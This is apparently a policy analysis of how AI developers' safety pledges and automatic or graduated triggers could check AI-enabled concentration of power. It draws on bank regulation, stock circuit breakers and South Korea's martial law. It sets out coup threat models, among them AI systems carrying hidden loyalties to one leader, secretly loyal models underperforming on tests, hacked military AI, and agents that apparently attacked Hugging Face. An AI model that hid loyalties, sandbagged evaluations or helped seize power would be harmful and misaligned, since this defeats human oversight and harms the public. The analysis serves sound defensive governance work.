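The decisions based on judgment were at least as drastic. The Associated Press reported that after the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, six months after dropping its pledge. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Pausing part of its training for a few weeks probably does not meet that condition, but it shows that a company can pause without a binding promise.

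These cases are weaker evidence about concentrated power. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have ignored the attack. If a company were quietly entrenching itself, there might be no victim to report it, and its managers might not see their growing power as a problem.

### What a promise costs to break

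A promise can restrain whoever makes it if the penalty for breaking it is severe enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a government that wants to reassure its rivals that it will not use powerful AI to destroy them. The paper identifies two difficulties. The gains from breaking the promise may grow to far exceed today's penalties, and the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have more power. Both difficulties also apply to an AI developer. Bad publicity might deter it from dropping a pledge today, but not when dropping the pledge would give it a decisive lead.

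So far, the law makes it only slightly harder for companies to change these clauses. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can change its binding safety plan as long as it explains any material change within 30 days, which resembles a comply-or-explain rule. But Anthropic and OpenAI both handle their legal obligations in documents separate from their safety frameworks, and OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Some of the more ambitious promises may therefore remain voluntary.

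A company could make its own clauses more credible by giving an outside body a veto over any weakening, or by delaying when a weakening takes effect. If Anthropic had promised to wait six months before applying any weaker standard, its May 2025 change could not have eased the requirement it was about to meet.

### Does competition justify the changes?

Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 5%. If one paused, the risk would fall only to 4%, so each developer can truthfully say that pausing alone would remove only a small part of the danger. But if all five keep developing for that reason, the risk stays at 5%.

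Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its presence at the frontier makes other developers safer. It should continue if its research and influence reduce those developers' combined risk by more than the one point it adds, and stop if they reduce it by less. Nobody has measured that reduction reliably, and a company that would lose billions by stopping is poorly placed to judge it alone.

Competition is therefore a good reason to write a conditional promise, such as a pledge to pause if the other leading developers do. It is a weaker reason for one company to rewrite an existing promise on its own, particularly after others have relied on it. The argument is weakest for a company that is far ahead. A developer with 41% of computing power and no close rival could not easily claim that a short pause would leave it behind. It could still point to a secretive foreign competitor, and under a clause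 like Anthropic's it would decide for itself how close that competitor was.

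## Whether fast AI-enabled entrenchment requires automatic responses

Fiscal rules and merger law give officials months to reach a decision, but an AI-enabled seizure of power might not. This worry supports an argument for automatic triggers that applies even to honest and determined officials, because they might simply be too slow. The argument has four premises:

1. AI could let a small group entrench itself before institutions finish deliberating.
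2. An indicator would move early enough to give warning.
3. A response could take effect without the consent of the people it restrains.
4. The cost of false triggers is tolerable.

### How AI could speed up a seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for worrying about speed in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator, they point out, needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of them may refuse an order. AI could remove this limit in three ways:

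- *Loyal workforces.* A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. In a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone has settled what they should do if an order is illegal.
- *Hidden loyalties.* A company's chief executive could have AI systems train the next generation of models to serve him secretly. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army bought systems that had it.
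- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military networks.

Such a group would not need to control most of an army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they all expect it to. This is why plotters seize radio stations. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of military AI systems obeying the plotters, if the other 90% are built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Such a coup might be over in hours.

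All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its report. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties also matter much less until governments and armies use AI widely. People disagree about how soon AI could become that capable. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years.

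Most threats to democracy have also been slow. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Venezuela had been democratic for decades when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Davidson adds that it is hard to say when such a process becomes a coup.

Officials in a case like Venezuela's have plenty of time but no obvious moment at which to act. A threshold would give them one, but that argument for automatic triggers doesn't depend on speed. Neither does the argument from a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, in which two AI companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president wants to block it, but economic forecasts produced by one of the companies' own systems predict disaster, and his proposal is quietly abandoned.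 An automatic trigger would help because the companies would need to win a vote to go ahead. The scenario takes six years, and deliberation fails because the advice is corrupt.

### When a faster decision helps

Officials can stop a group from entrenching itself only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time to entrench

An automatic trigger saves only the time needed to decide. Suppose a quarterly indicator takes four months to register a change, a legislature takes six months to decide, and a freeze takes one month to carry out. The full response then takes eleven months with ordinary debate and five with an automatic trigger, so the trigger makes a difference only against a group that needs between five and eleven months to entrench itself. Debate is fast enough against slower groups, and neither approach is fast enough against a coup that takes a weekend.

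Faster detection helps both designs. If the monitor could detect a change in one month instead of four, ordinary debate would be fast enough to respond to a threat that takes nine months, and the automatic trigger would be fast enough for one that takes three.

### Whether the indicator would move

A developer's share of computing power would miss most of the routes to power that Forethought describes.

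| Route | Would the share rise? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A head of state makes military AI obey him alone | No | Records of who can give orders |
| A developer hides loyalties in its models | No | Audits of models and training data |
| A government merges the leading AI projects | Yes, at once | The merger itself |
| An attacker hacks military AI | No | Perhaps nothing until the attack |
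| A company secretly builds weapons | Only if it needs more chips | Inspections of factories |

The people involved would also try to hide what they were doing. Forethought warns that they could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it. Automated factories might build a private army quickly with almost nobody involved, whereas raising one today takes many people a long time, and somebody would notice. A company hiding a model could also leave it out of the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires.

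Better indicators for these routes would measure control, such as how many military AI systems one person can command or how many people can use a model without its safeguards. A few checks could trigger an immediate response. For example, Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and checking regularly that it has not changed. A computer could refuse to run any model whose fingerprint no longer matches. The check takes seconds and requires no estimate, but it cannot detect a loyalty that someone inserted during training.

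Many of Forethought's other proposals need no trigger. For example, armed forces could always buy AI from several developers and never let one person command enough systems to stage a coup. Permanent limits like these do not depend on anyone recognising the danger in time, and neither do the capital buffers that banks hold in normal times. Forethought expects that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and permanent limits make such opportunities rarer.

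### South Korea's six hours of martial law

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He banned political activity, including sessions of the National Assembly, and sent soldiers and police to the Assembly building. There had been no warning in any published number. Opposition politicians had claimed in September that he was preparing for martial law, partly because of his choice of defence minister, but his office called the claim groundless.

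South Korea's constitution already required the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demanded it (Library of Congress, 2024). About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and all voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at 4:30 a.m.

A legislature can therefore act as fast as a coup develops, at least when it faces a simple question and has a clear rule for answering it. But if soldiers had kept out forty of those 190 members, the vote would have fallen short and martial law would have stayed in force. Yoon had ordered a commander to break down the doors and drag the members out, according to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and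 police". AI soldiers loyal to the president would not have held back in this way.

Judging Yoon took much longer than stopping him. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison, and an appeals court is due to rule on his case in January 2027, according to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). This favours designs that let somebody stop a dangerous act within hours and give a court months to decide who was right.

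### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges have an automatic response to crashes: "circuit breakers", which halt all trading when prices fall too fast. The exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in a day. Under the present rules, described in the investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In March 2020, 7% falls triggered two halts in four days, the first market-wide halts since 1997 (Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*), and two more the following week.

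Circuit breakers suit a stock exchange because everyone can see the index from second to second, and because the exchanges control the trading systems, so no trader can refuse to stop. A needless halt also does little harm, since it ends after 15 minutes. By contrast, a developer's share of computing power is a quarterly estimate that the developer may dispute, and a needless freeze could last for months. The length of the response matters because most alarms about rare dangers are false.

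Regulators have also had chances to correct the thresholds. Until February 2013, they were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, according to the SEC, the American market regulator. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour, without a market-wide halt. The rules that took effect in 2013 lowered the thresholds and used a broader index. Nobody could correct a threshold for AI power this way after a developer had entrenched itself.

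China had a worse experience with its circuit breaker, which started in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. It closed the market on the first trading day of the year and again on the fourth, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors who saw the first halt had reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a second halt could prevent it. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

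A threshold for AI power could have the same effect. It might encourage developers to rush their chip purchases and lead someone planning a coup to act sooner. China's regulators were at least able to drop their rule after four days, because they controlled it rather than the traders.

### The 60-day clock and Libya

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a deadline for American presidents who send forces into "hostilities" without the approval of Congress. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days after that, or up to 90 if the forces need time to withdraw safely. The law requires the operation to end unless Congress acts to authorise it or extend the deadline.

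In March 2011 President Obama reported to Congress that American forces had begun air strikes in Libya. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May, but the operation continued. In June his administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, because there were no American ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire and little risk of American casualties. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had reportedly disagreed. The House of Representatives voted against authorising the operation, but also against a bill to cut off most of its funding. A judge dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress, and NATO's campaign continued until October.

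Unlike a circuit breaker, which halts trading without any action by traders, this deadline depends on the person it restrains. It is automatic as written, but the president has to carry out the response by withdrawing his own forces, and in practice he also decided whether the law applied.

A freeze on new chips could work more like a circuit breaker, because chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply the developer, but the developer could still use the chips it already has. A rule against misusing those chips would depend on the developer's cooperation, unless somebody else controlled the data centres. It is even harder to find an outsider who could carry out the response against a government. Forethought's best suggestion is that armed forces rely on several AI companies, with contracts that limit what the systems will do. A president could not change those terms alone but could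 put heavy pressure on the companies.

### Between automatic action and ordinary debate

Legislators who want speed have alternatives to a fully automatic freeze.

A legislature can authorise a named official in advance to order a freeze as soon as certain facts appear. This saves the months it would take to pass a law, but the official may still hesitate.

A court or regulator can impose a provisional hold, which stops an activity at once, and examine the facts while it lasts. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Similarly, a regulator could stop the developer at 41% from buying chips for 30 days while inspectors count the ones it has. The hold would lapse unless a court confirmed it, so a false alarm would delay the developer by a month. If the regulator can order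 a hold within a week, the hold is almost as good as an automatic trigger, because with the timings above it is fast enough against any group that needs more than about five and a quarter months to entrench itself.

*Authority that expires.* British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can issue new ones. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lasted more than forty years because each president renewed it. An expiry date is therefore useful only if someone other than the person holding the power decides whether to renew it. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal require a larger majority than the last.

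### Whom the default favours

If the bodies that are supposed to decide cannot meet, the default decides for them.

| Rule | If nobody can vote or rule | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean martial law today | It continues | The president |
| Freeze with a legislative override | It continues | The developer's rivals |
| Hold that lapses unless a court confirms it | It ends | The developer |
| Emergency power that lapses unless the legislature renews it | It ends | The people it restrains |

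South Korean legislators have tried to reverse the default for martial law. Under a draft amendment described in The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, martial law would end if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. If a president sealed off the building to prevent a vote, his decree would therefore lapse. The drawback is that martial law would also lapse if an invasion kept legislators from meeting.

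The amendment failed in May 2026 because of another default. It needed 191 votes in an Assembly that then had 286 members, so staying away had the same effect as voting no. Yoon's former party boycotted one vote and blocked the next with a filibuster. In November the speaker announced that the Assembly would lead a new attempt to revise the constitution (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

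It is sensible to choose a default that disadvantages whoever can cause the paralysis. A president can close a legislature, so his emergency powers should lapse unless it approves them. A developer might delay a court with repeated motions or hack its computers, so a hold on the developer should perhaps continue until the court has ruled. But a government could then prolong the hold by obstructing the court. No single default protects against both kinds of obstruction, which is a reason to limit what a hold can do.

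### A power worth seizing

Any power to restrain a leading AI developer would also be useful to someone planning a coup. President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law, which the constitution reserves for war and similar emergencies. He cited the opposition's conduct in the Assembly and suspicions of election fraud, but all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found that no such emergency existed (I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon*). He was also supposed to discuss the decree with his cabinet first, but several of the 11 members he called in testified that he simply told them what he had decided (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). Forethought imagines an AI version of this abuse, in which a head of state carries out a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

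This objection is stronger against discretionary powers than against automatic ones. An official who may freeze any dangerous developer can use that power against one that criticises the government, whereas a fixed rule lets her freeze only a developer whose reading is above 40%. She could still press the monitor to change the reading, and a developer with superior hacking skills could falsify a rival's figure to have it frozen at a decisive moment. An automatic trigger therefore makes the monitor's independence and computer security much more important.

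The damage also depends on what the power allows. Someone who captures a power to take over a developer gets its chips and models, while a power to stop its chip purchases lets them hold the developer back but gives them neither. For a similar reason, Forethought advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

Forethought also proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. In another of its scenarios, however, a president stages a coup by hacking into military AI, disabling some systems and using the rest to impose martial law. A single off-switch for the whole army would make it easier to disable systems this way. Separate switches for separate units, held by different people, would limit how much someone who stole one could turn off, but defenders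 would have to reach several of those people during a coup.

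## Graduated responses tied to levels of AI power concentration

A rule with a single threshold of 40% treats a developer with 41% of computing power the same as one with 80%. A *graduated response ladder* ties mild responses to low levels of an indicator and severe ones to high levels. Mild responses are also more credible, because officials have less reason to avoid carrying them out.

### Five categories of bank

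The system of graduated responses with the longest record is for American banks. Before 1991, regulators could choose how to deal with a failing bank and often chose weak measures. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act, and later that year Congress created one, called *Prompt Corrective Action*.

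Regulators put each bank in one of five categories. The ratios below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Total capital, tier 1 capital and common equity are given as percentages of risk-weighted assets, and each is defined more narrowly than the one before. Leverage is tier 1 capital as a percentage of all assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
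|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

One bad ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, is for banks whose tangible equity (roughly, tier 1 capital) is 2% of total assets or less.

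No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. The other measures depend on the bank's category, and each category includes the mandatory measures of the one above it.

| Category | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | No dividends; a plan within 45 days to restore capital; limits on growth; permission for acquisitions and new branches | Dismissing directors or senior managers |
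| Significantly undercapitalised | Limits on executives' pay; at least one further measure | Which measure: for example, selling new shares, shrinking the bank or replacing its board |
| Critically undercapitalised | Permission for any unusual transaction; closure or another documented action within 90 days | The alternative to closure |

Some measures on this ladder are more binding than others. The ban on dividends applies as soon as a bank has notice of its category. For significantly undercapitalised banks, the law presumes that regulators will make the bank raise new capital, restrict its dealings with affiliates and cap the interest it pays on deposits. Regulators can omit one of these measures only if they determine that it would not serve the law's purpose.

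A regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver to wind up a critically undercapitalised bank or a conservator to run it. The regulator may take a different action if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees, but that decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent, improving bank that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify as viable.

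After offering a hearing, regulators can also move an unsafe bank down one category even if its capital is adequate, but they can't use this power to put a bank in the lowest category.

### A slow indicator

The financial crisis was the ladder's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble when the period ended, 46 had closed or merged at little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. As a percentage of assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through the ladder's steps.

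GAO blames the capital indicator, because a bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate before its capital does. By the time the ladder of responses applies, it may be too late to save the bank. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A review by the regulators' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that the regulators mostly followed the rules, and it also pointed to the limits of a framework based on capital.

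Regulators' discretion worked no better. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators could have acted on what they knew, but GAO found that in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or entered the ladder.

These figures leave out banks that avoided the ladder by keeping their capital up. Regulators told GAO that the system encourages this, which would explain why Edge and Meisenzahl found so many assets in banks just above the 10% line. The ladder may therefore have deterred many banks from letting their capital fall, even though it rescued few of the banks whose capital did fall.

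### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its capital ratios did not reflect most of those losses.

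On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, notes that the bank was "well" capitalised until just before it collapsed. That is the top category, so none of the ladder's corrective measures applied before the bank closed.

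Supervisors had been finding problems since 2018 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concludes that supervisors did not escalate these problems in time, and reports an estimated loss to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion from the two failures. GAO again asked for triggers based on measures other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198% in two years, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks, so a trigger for fast growth would probably have flagged it.

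Regulators have both tightened and loosened the existing thresholds. They raised some capital ratios in 2013. A later rule from the OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, removed an extra leverage test from the definition of "well capitalised" for banks in the largest groups. Since April 2026 that test has been a separate buffer, and a bank that falls short of it can still count as well capitalised (American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*).

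### Rising majorities for emergency powers

Bruce Ackerman's 2004 proposal would place graduated limits on rulers by requiring a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed. A president could declare an emergency at once, but the powers would lapse within a week or two unless the legislature approved them. Each extension would last two months. The table shows how this would work in a legislature of 300 members if every member votes.

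| Extension | Share required | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simple majority | 151 | 150 |
| Second | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Third | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Each later one | 80% | 240 | 61 |

This ladder depends on the calendar, so nobody has to measure how much power the president has gathered, and no one can pressure a monitor to change the figure. It also reverses the default that let Jimmy Carter's Iran emergency last more than forty years. South Africa's constitution has a shorter version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

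The drawback is that 61 members could end the emergency powers during a real war, leaving the government to manage with ordinary laws. The ladder also works only if the opposition is free to vote. A president who has jailed enough opponents, or whose party holds 240 seats, could renew the powers indefinitely.

### Mehta's buffers for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the most detailed set of graduated responses for AI, adapted from the international bank rules. "Macro-prudential" rules address risks that build up across a whole industry. The proposal covers the systems that AI laboratories use internally, which are often more capable than those they release. A government clearinghouse would pass reports of dangerous capabilities or security breaches to groups that have already prepared responses, and three metrics would be used to set controls on each model.

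*Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed models so far.

*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × tester's independence × tester's access)

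An hour of work by the laboratory's own staff counts for less than an hour by an outsider with the same access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour in which the person can only send the model questions.

The *Alignment Robustness Score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations.

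Mehta works through a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, which gives an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the scores are uncertain because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do. The rule therefore uses the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, which roughly doubles the ECAR and moves the model into the top tier.

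| Metric | Model's score | Illustrative threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | Top tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The testers had spent 1,680 hours, but the laboratory's own team accounted for 1,200 of those, which counted as only 360. The laboratory would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and submit the model to outside evaluation.

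The controls also tighten when the whole industry speeds up. Mehta's *Capability Surge Index*, modeled on the credit-to-GDP gap, tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important laboratories, along with benchmark trends and newly crossed danger thresholds. The official in charge must respond to the index publicly but decides how far to tighten, as under the bank rules. But Mehta gives no equivalent of the buffer guide, so critics would find it harder to tell when the official had departed from the index.

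Discretion would be too slow for a sudden jump, so controls tighten as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance, even if the index does not yet reflect the jump. Mehta's combination of guided discretion for gradual change and an automatic trigger for abrupt change seems sensible.

The index is flawed because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the frontier. If every laboratory's best model became twice as autonomous, the autonomy scores in the ECAR part of the index would stay the same, and detecting the rise would depend on the benchmarks and danger thresholds.

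Mehta acknowledges other weaknesses. The thresholds are invented, nobody has tested the metrics, and the American agencies that would run the system have no mandate to enforce it. Heavy compliance costs could entrench the largest laboratories, and a government could use the reporting system to coerce companies it dislikes. Mehta's safeguards against coercion include judicial review, legal limits on how officials use the data, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the system.

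The proposal addresses accidents, misuse and loss of control, not political power. A laboratory's share of computing power can place it in the strictest group, but only because its failure would endanger others. A well-tested, robust model that reliably followed a would-be dictator's instructions could score well on two of the three metrics.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* contains another AI scale, also concerned with safety. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed signs of trouble, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The institute leaves specific responses to later publications, so reaching a level doesn't trigger a set action.

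### How concentrated is computing power?

Graduated responses to AI power concentration need an indicator, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, is an obvious candidate. Where only a group's combined market share is known, the table assumes that its members have equal shares, which gives the lowest possible HHI.

| What is measured | Known shares | Minimum HHI |
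|---|---|---|
| Ownership, three cloud companies | Two thirds in total | 1,480 |
| Ownership, five cloud and internet companies | 71% in total | 1,010 |
| Use, five American developers only | OpenAI 28%, Anthropic 19% | 2,080 |

Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control over two thirds of AI computing capacity. The other shares come from Epoch AI. The two ownership figures are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% between them. They probably measure different things or come from different dates.

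Most of the HHI of 2,080 comes from counting only five developers, since five equal firms would already have an HHI of 2,000. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the developers themselves, even though it exceeds 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines. If the total included all the AI computing power in the world, the minimum contribution from the same five would be only about 260 to 580 points.

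The HHI also does not show how far ahead the largest developer is. The index is about 2,550 if one developer rises to 41% and the other four share the rest equally, and almost the same if two developers have 33% each and the other three share the rest equally. The largest developer's share is therefore a better indicator for a ladder aimed at one dominant actor, and the monitor could publish the HHI alongside it.

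### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. The indicator is the developer's share of the computing power used by the leading developers, as in the 41% case. Nobody knows what share is dangerous, so the percentages are placeholders.

| Level | Response | Degree of binding | Who declares | Who may override | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
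| 25% | *Disclosure:* the developer submits its purchase, rental and partnership contracts every quarter | Automatic without override | Monitor | Nobody | Below 20% for a year |
| 33% | *Explanation:* within 60 days the regulator limits purchases or publishes reasons and a forecast | Comply or explain | Monitor | Regulator, by explaining | Below 28% |
| 40% | *Presumption:* new chips need permission, which the regulator refuses unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Rebuttable presumption | Monitor, once inspectors confirm the count | A court, on the developer's evidence | Below 35%, or after a year without fresh confirmation |
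| 50%, or 40% after a rise of 10 points in a quarter | *Provisional hold:* no new chips for 30 days | Automatic with override | Monitor | A court | After 30 days, unless a court extends the hold by up to 90 days at a time |

The mildest response, handing over contracts, is the most binding because it does a developer little harm even when it is unnecessary. The hold can do much more damage, so it has an override and an expiry date. The levels are at least 7 points apart, more than the 5-point margin of error assumed earlier, so an ordinary error should not move a developer by more than one level.

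A regulator who misses the 60-day deadline would have to apply the 40% response. Otherwise she could avoid a decision by staying silent, as American officials did after the coup in Egypt.

The ladder could also include a power like the one bank regulators have to move a bank down a category. If a developer conceals a training run, for example, the regulator could apply the next response up. This would catch some dangers that measuring the share of chips would miss. But a vindictive government could use the power to harass a developer, so it should not extend to the hold. The regulator also might not use it, given how rarely bank regulators acted early on what they knew.

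### The developer at 41%

At 28%, the developer already has to disclose its contracts. At the growth rates in the original example, it reaches 33% after about ten months, 40% after a little under two years and 50% after a little over three years.

When the share is 33%, the regulator might blame a temporary rental contract and forecast that the share will fall by summer. If it has risen to 36% by then, she will find her next excuse harder to defend.

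When the reading reaches 41%, inspectors already have two years of contracts. If these reduce the margin of error from 5 points to 1, the chance that the true share is above 40% rises from about 65% to about 97%. The presumption then applies, and the developer has to show that its share does not give it lasting power over others.

If it fails and the regulator refuses all new chips, its share falls below 35% in about three months as rivals grow. If the regulator gives permission too easily, a rival or customer should be able to ask the court to enforce the presumption, as the states did when the Justice Department cleared the Paramount merger.

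### A correction from 41% to 38%

Suppose the monitor corrects the 41% figure to 38% two quarters later. The developer never crossed the threshold, but 38% is above the exit level, so the restriction, if still in force, would continue. Drafters should let a correction cancel any restriction that the corrected figure would not have triggered.

The quick exit limits the damage in the meantime. If the regulator refuses all new chips, even the uncorrected share will fall below 35% by the next quarterly report, which ends the restriction. By then the developer's true share will have dropped from 38% to about 32%. The rule could let the developer make up the missed purchases without asking permission.

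An upward correction, from 38% to 41%, should apply only from the day the monitor publishes it. Otherwise purchases that were lawful when the developer made them would become violations. A fixed timetable for corrections would also spare the monitor from choosing when to admit a mistake about a powerful company.

### A developer that splits in two

The developer could avoid reaching 41% by putting some of its chips in a separate company, so that one company has 24% and the other 17%. Both shares are below the lowest level. The HHI falls by 2 × 24 × 17 = 816, to about 1,735, although the same people may still control all the chips.

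Because the developer has to stay below 20% for a year before it can stop submitting contracts, inspectors can see its agreements with the new company and could assign chips to whoever decides what runs on them. If the developer hides the agreements, the monitor could count all the disputed chips as the developer's, following Mehta's principle that secrecy should make the estimate less favourable.

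Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by rejecting an undercapitalised bank's recovery plan unless every company that controls the bank guarantees it. A rule could likewise require a developer's affiliates to accept any limit on the developer's purchases.

Some cases would still be difficult. For example, this test would count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as Microsoft's, but if OpenAI could redirect those chips in a crisis, the count would understate OpenAI's power.

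### A government as the concentrated actor

This ladder would do little against a government, which might stay far below 25% and may employ both the monitor and the regulator. If it employs both, even a correct reading would lead to action only if the government restrained itself. The 60-day limit depended on the same self-restraint during the Libya campaign.

Ackerman's ladder of rising majorities is more useful here because nobody has to estimate anyone's share of AI power. Suppose a law lets the president take exclusive control of a frontier model in an emergency. The power could lapse after two weeks unless the legislature renewed it, and the vote needed for renewal could rise over time from a simple majority to 80%.

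Somebody would still have to cut off the president's access if the vote failed. The law could require the AI company to do it, since the company might be running the model on its own machines. But the president could threaten its managers or send soldiers to the data centre, so this requirement would be a much weaker safeguard than a supplier's refusal to sell chips to a private developer. It would be weaker still if the government had its own copy of the model.

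### From 24% to 52% in one report

A developer could also pass every level at once, for instance by merging with its largest rival. If it was at 24% before the merger, it would have had no disclosure duty, so the monitor would know little about it when the most important decision had to be made. All four responses should apply immediately, and the hold should not wait for the regulator's explanation or the inspectors' count.

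Because of the margin of error, a reading of 52% leaves roughly a one in five chance that the true share is below 50%. Even then, the alternative condition for a hold is met, because the share is almost certainly above 40% and a rise of 28 points is far too large to be an error. Inspectors could use the 30 days to collect contracts, and the court could end the hold early if the share rose for an innocent reason, such as a rival's bankruptcy.

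It would be better for the regulator to learn of a jump before it happens. Chip sellers, cloud companies and merging developers could be required to give notice of any deal that would take a buyer above 40%, so that the regulator can decide before the chips change hands. Notice would not help with a jump that involves no new chips. If a developer's models suddenly became much better at designing their successors, the developer could pull far ahead of its rivals while its share stayed at 24%, just as Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while still in the top category.
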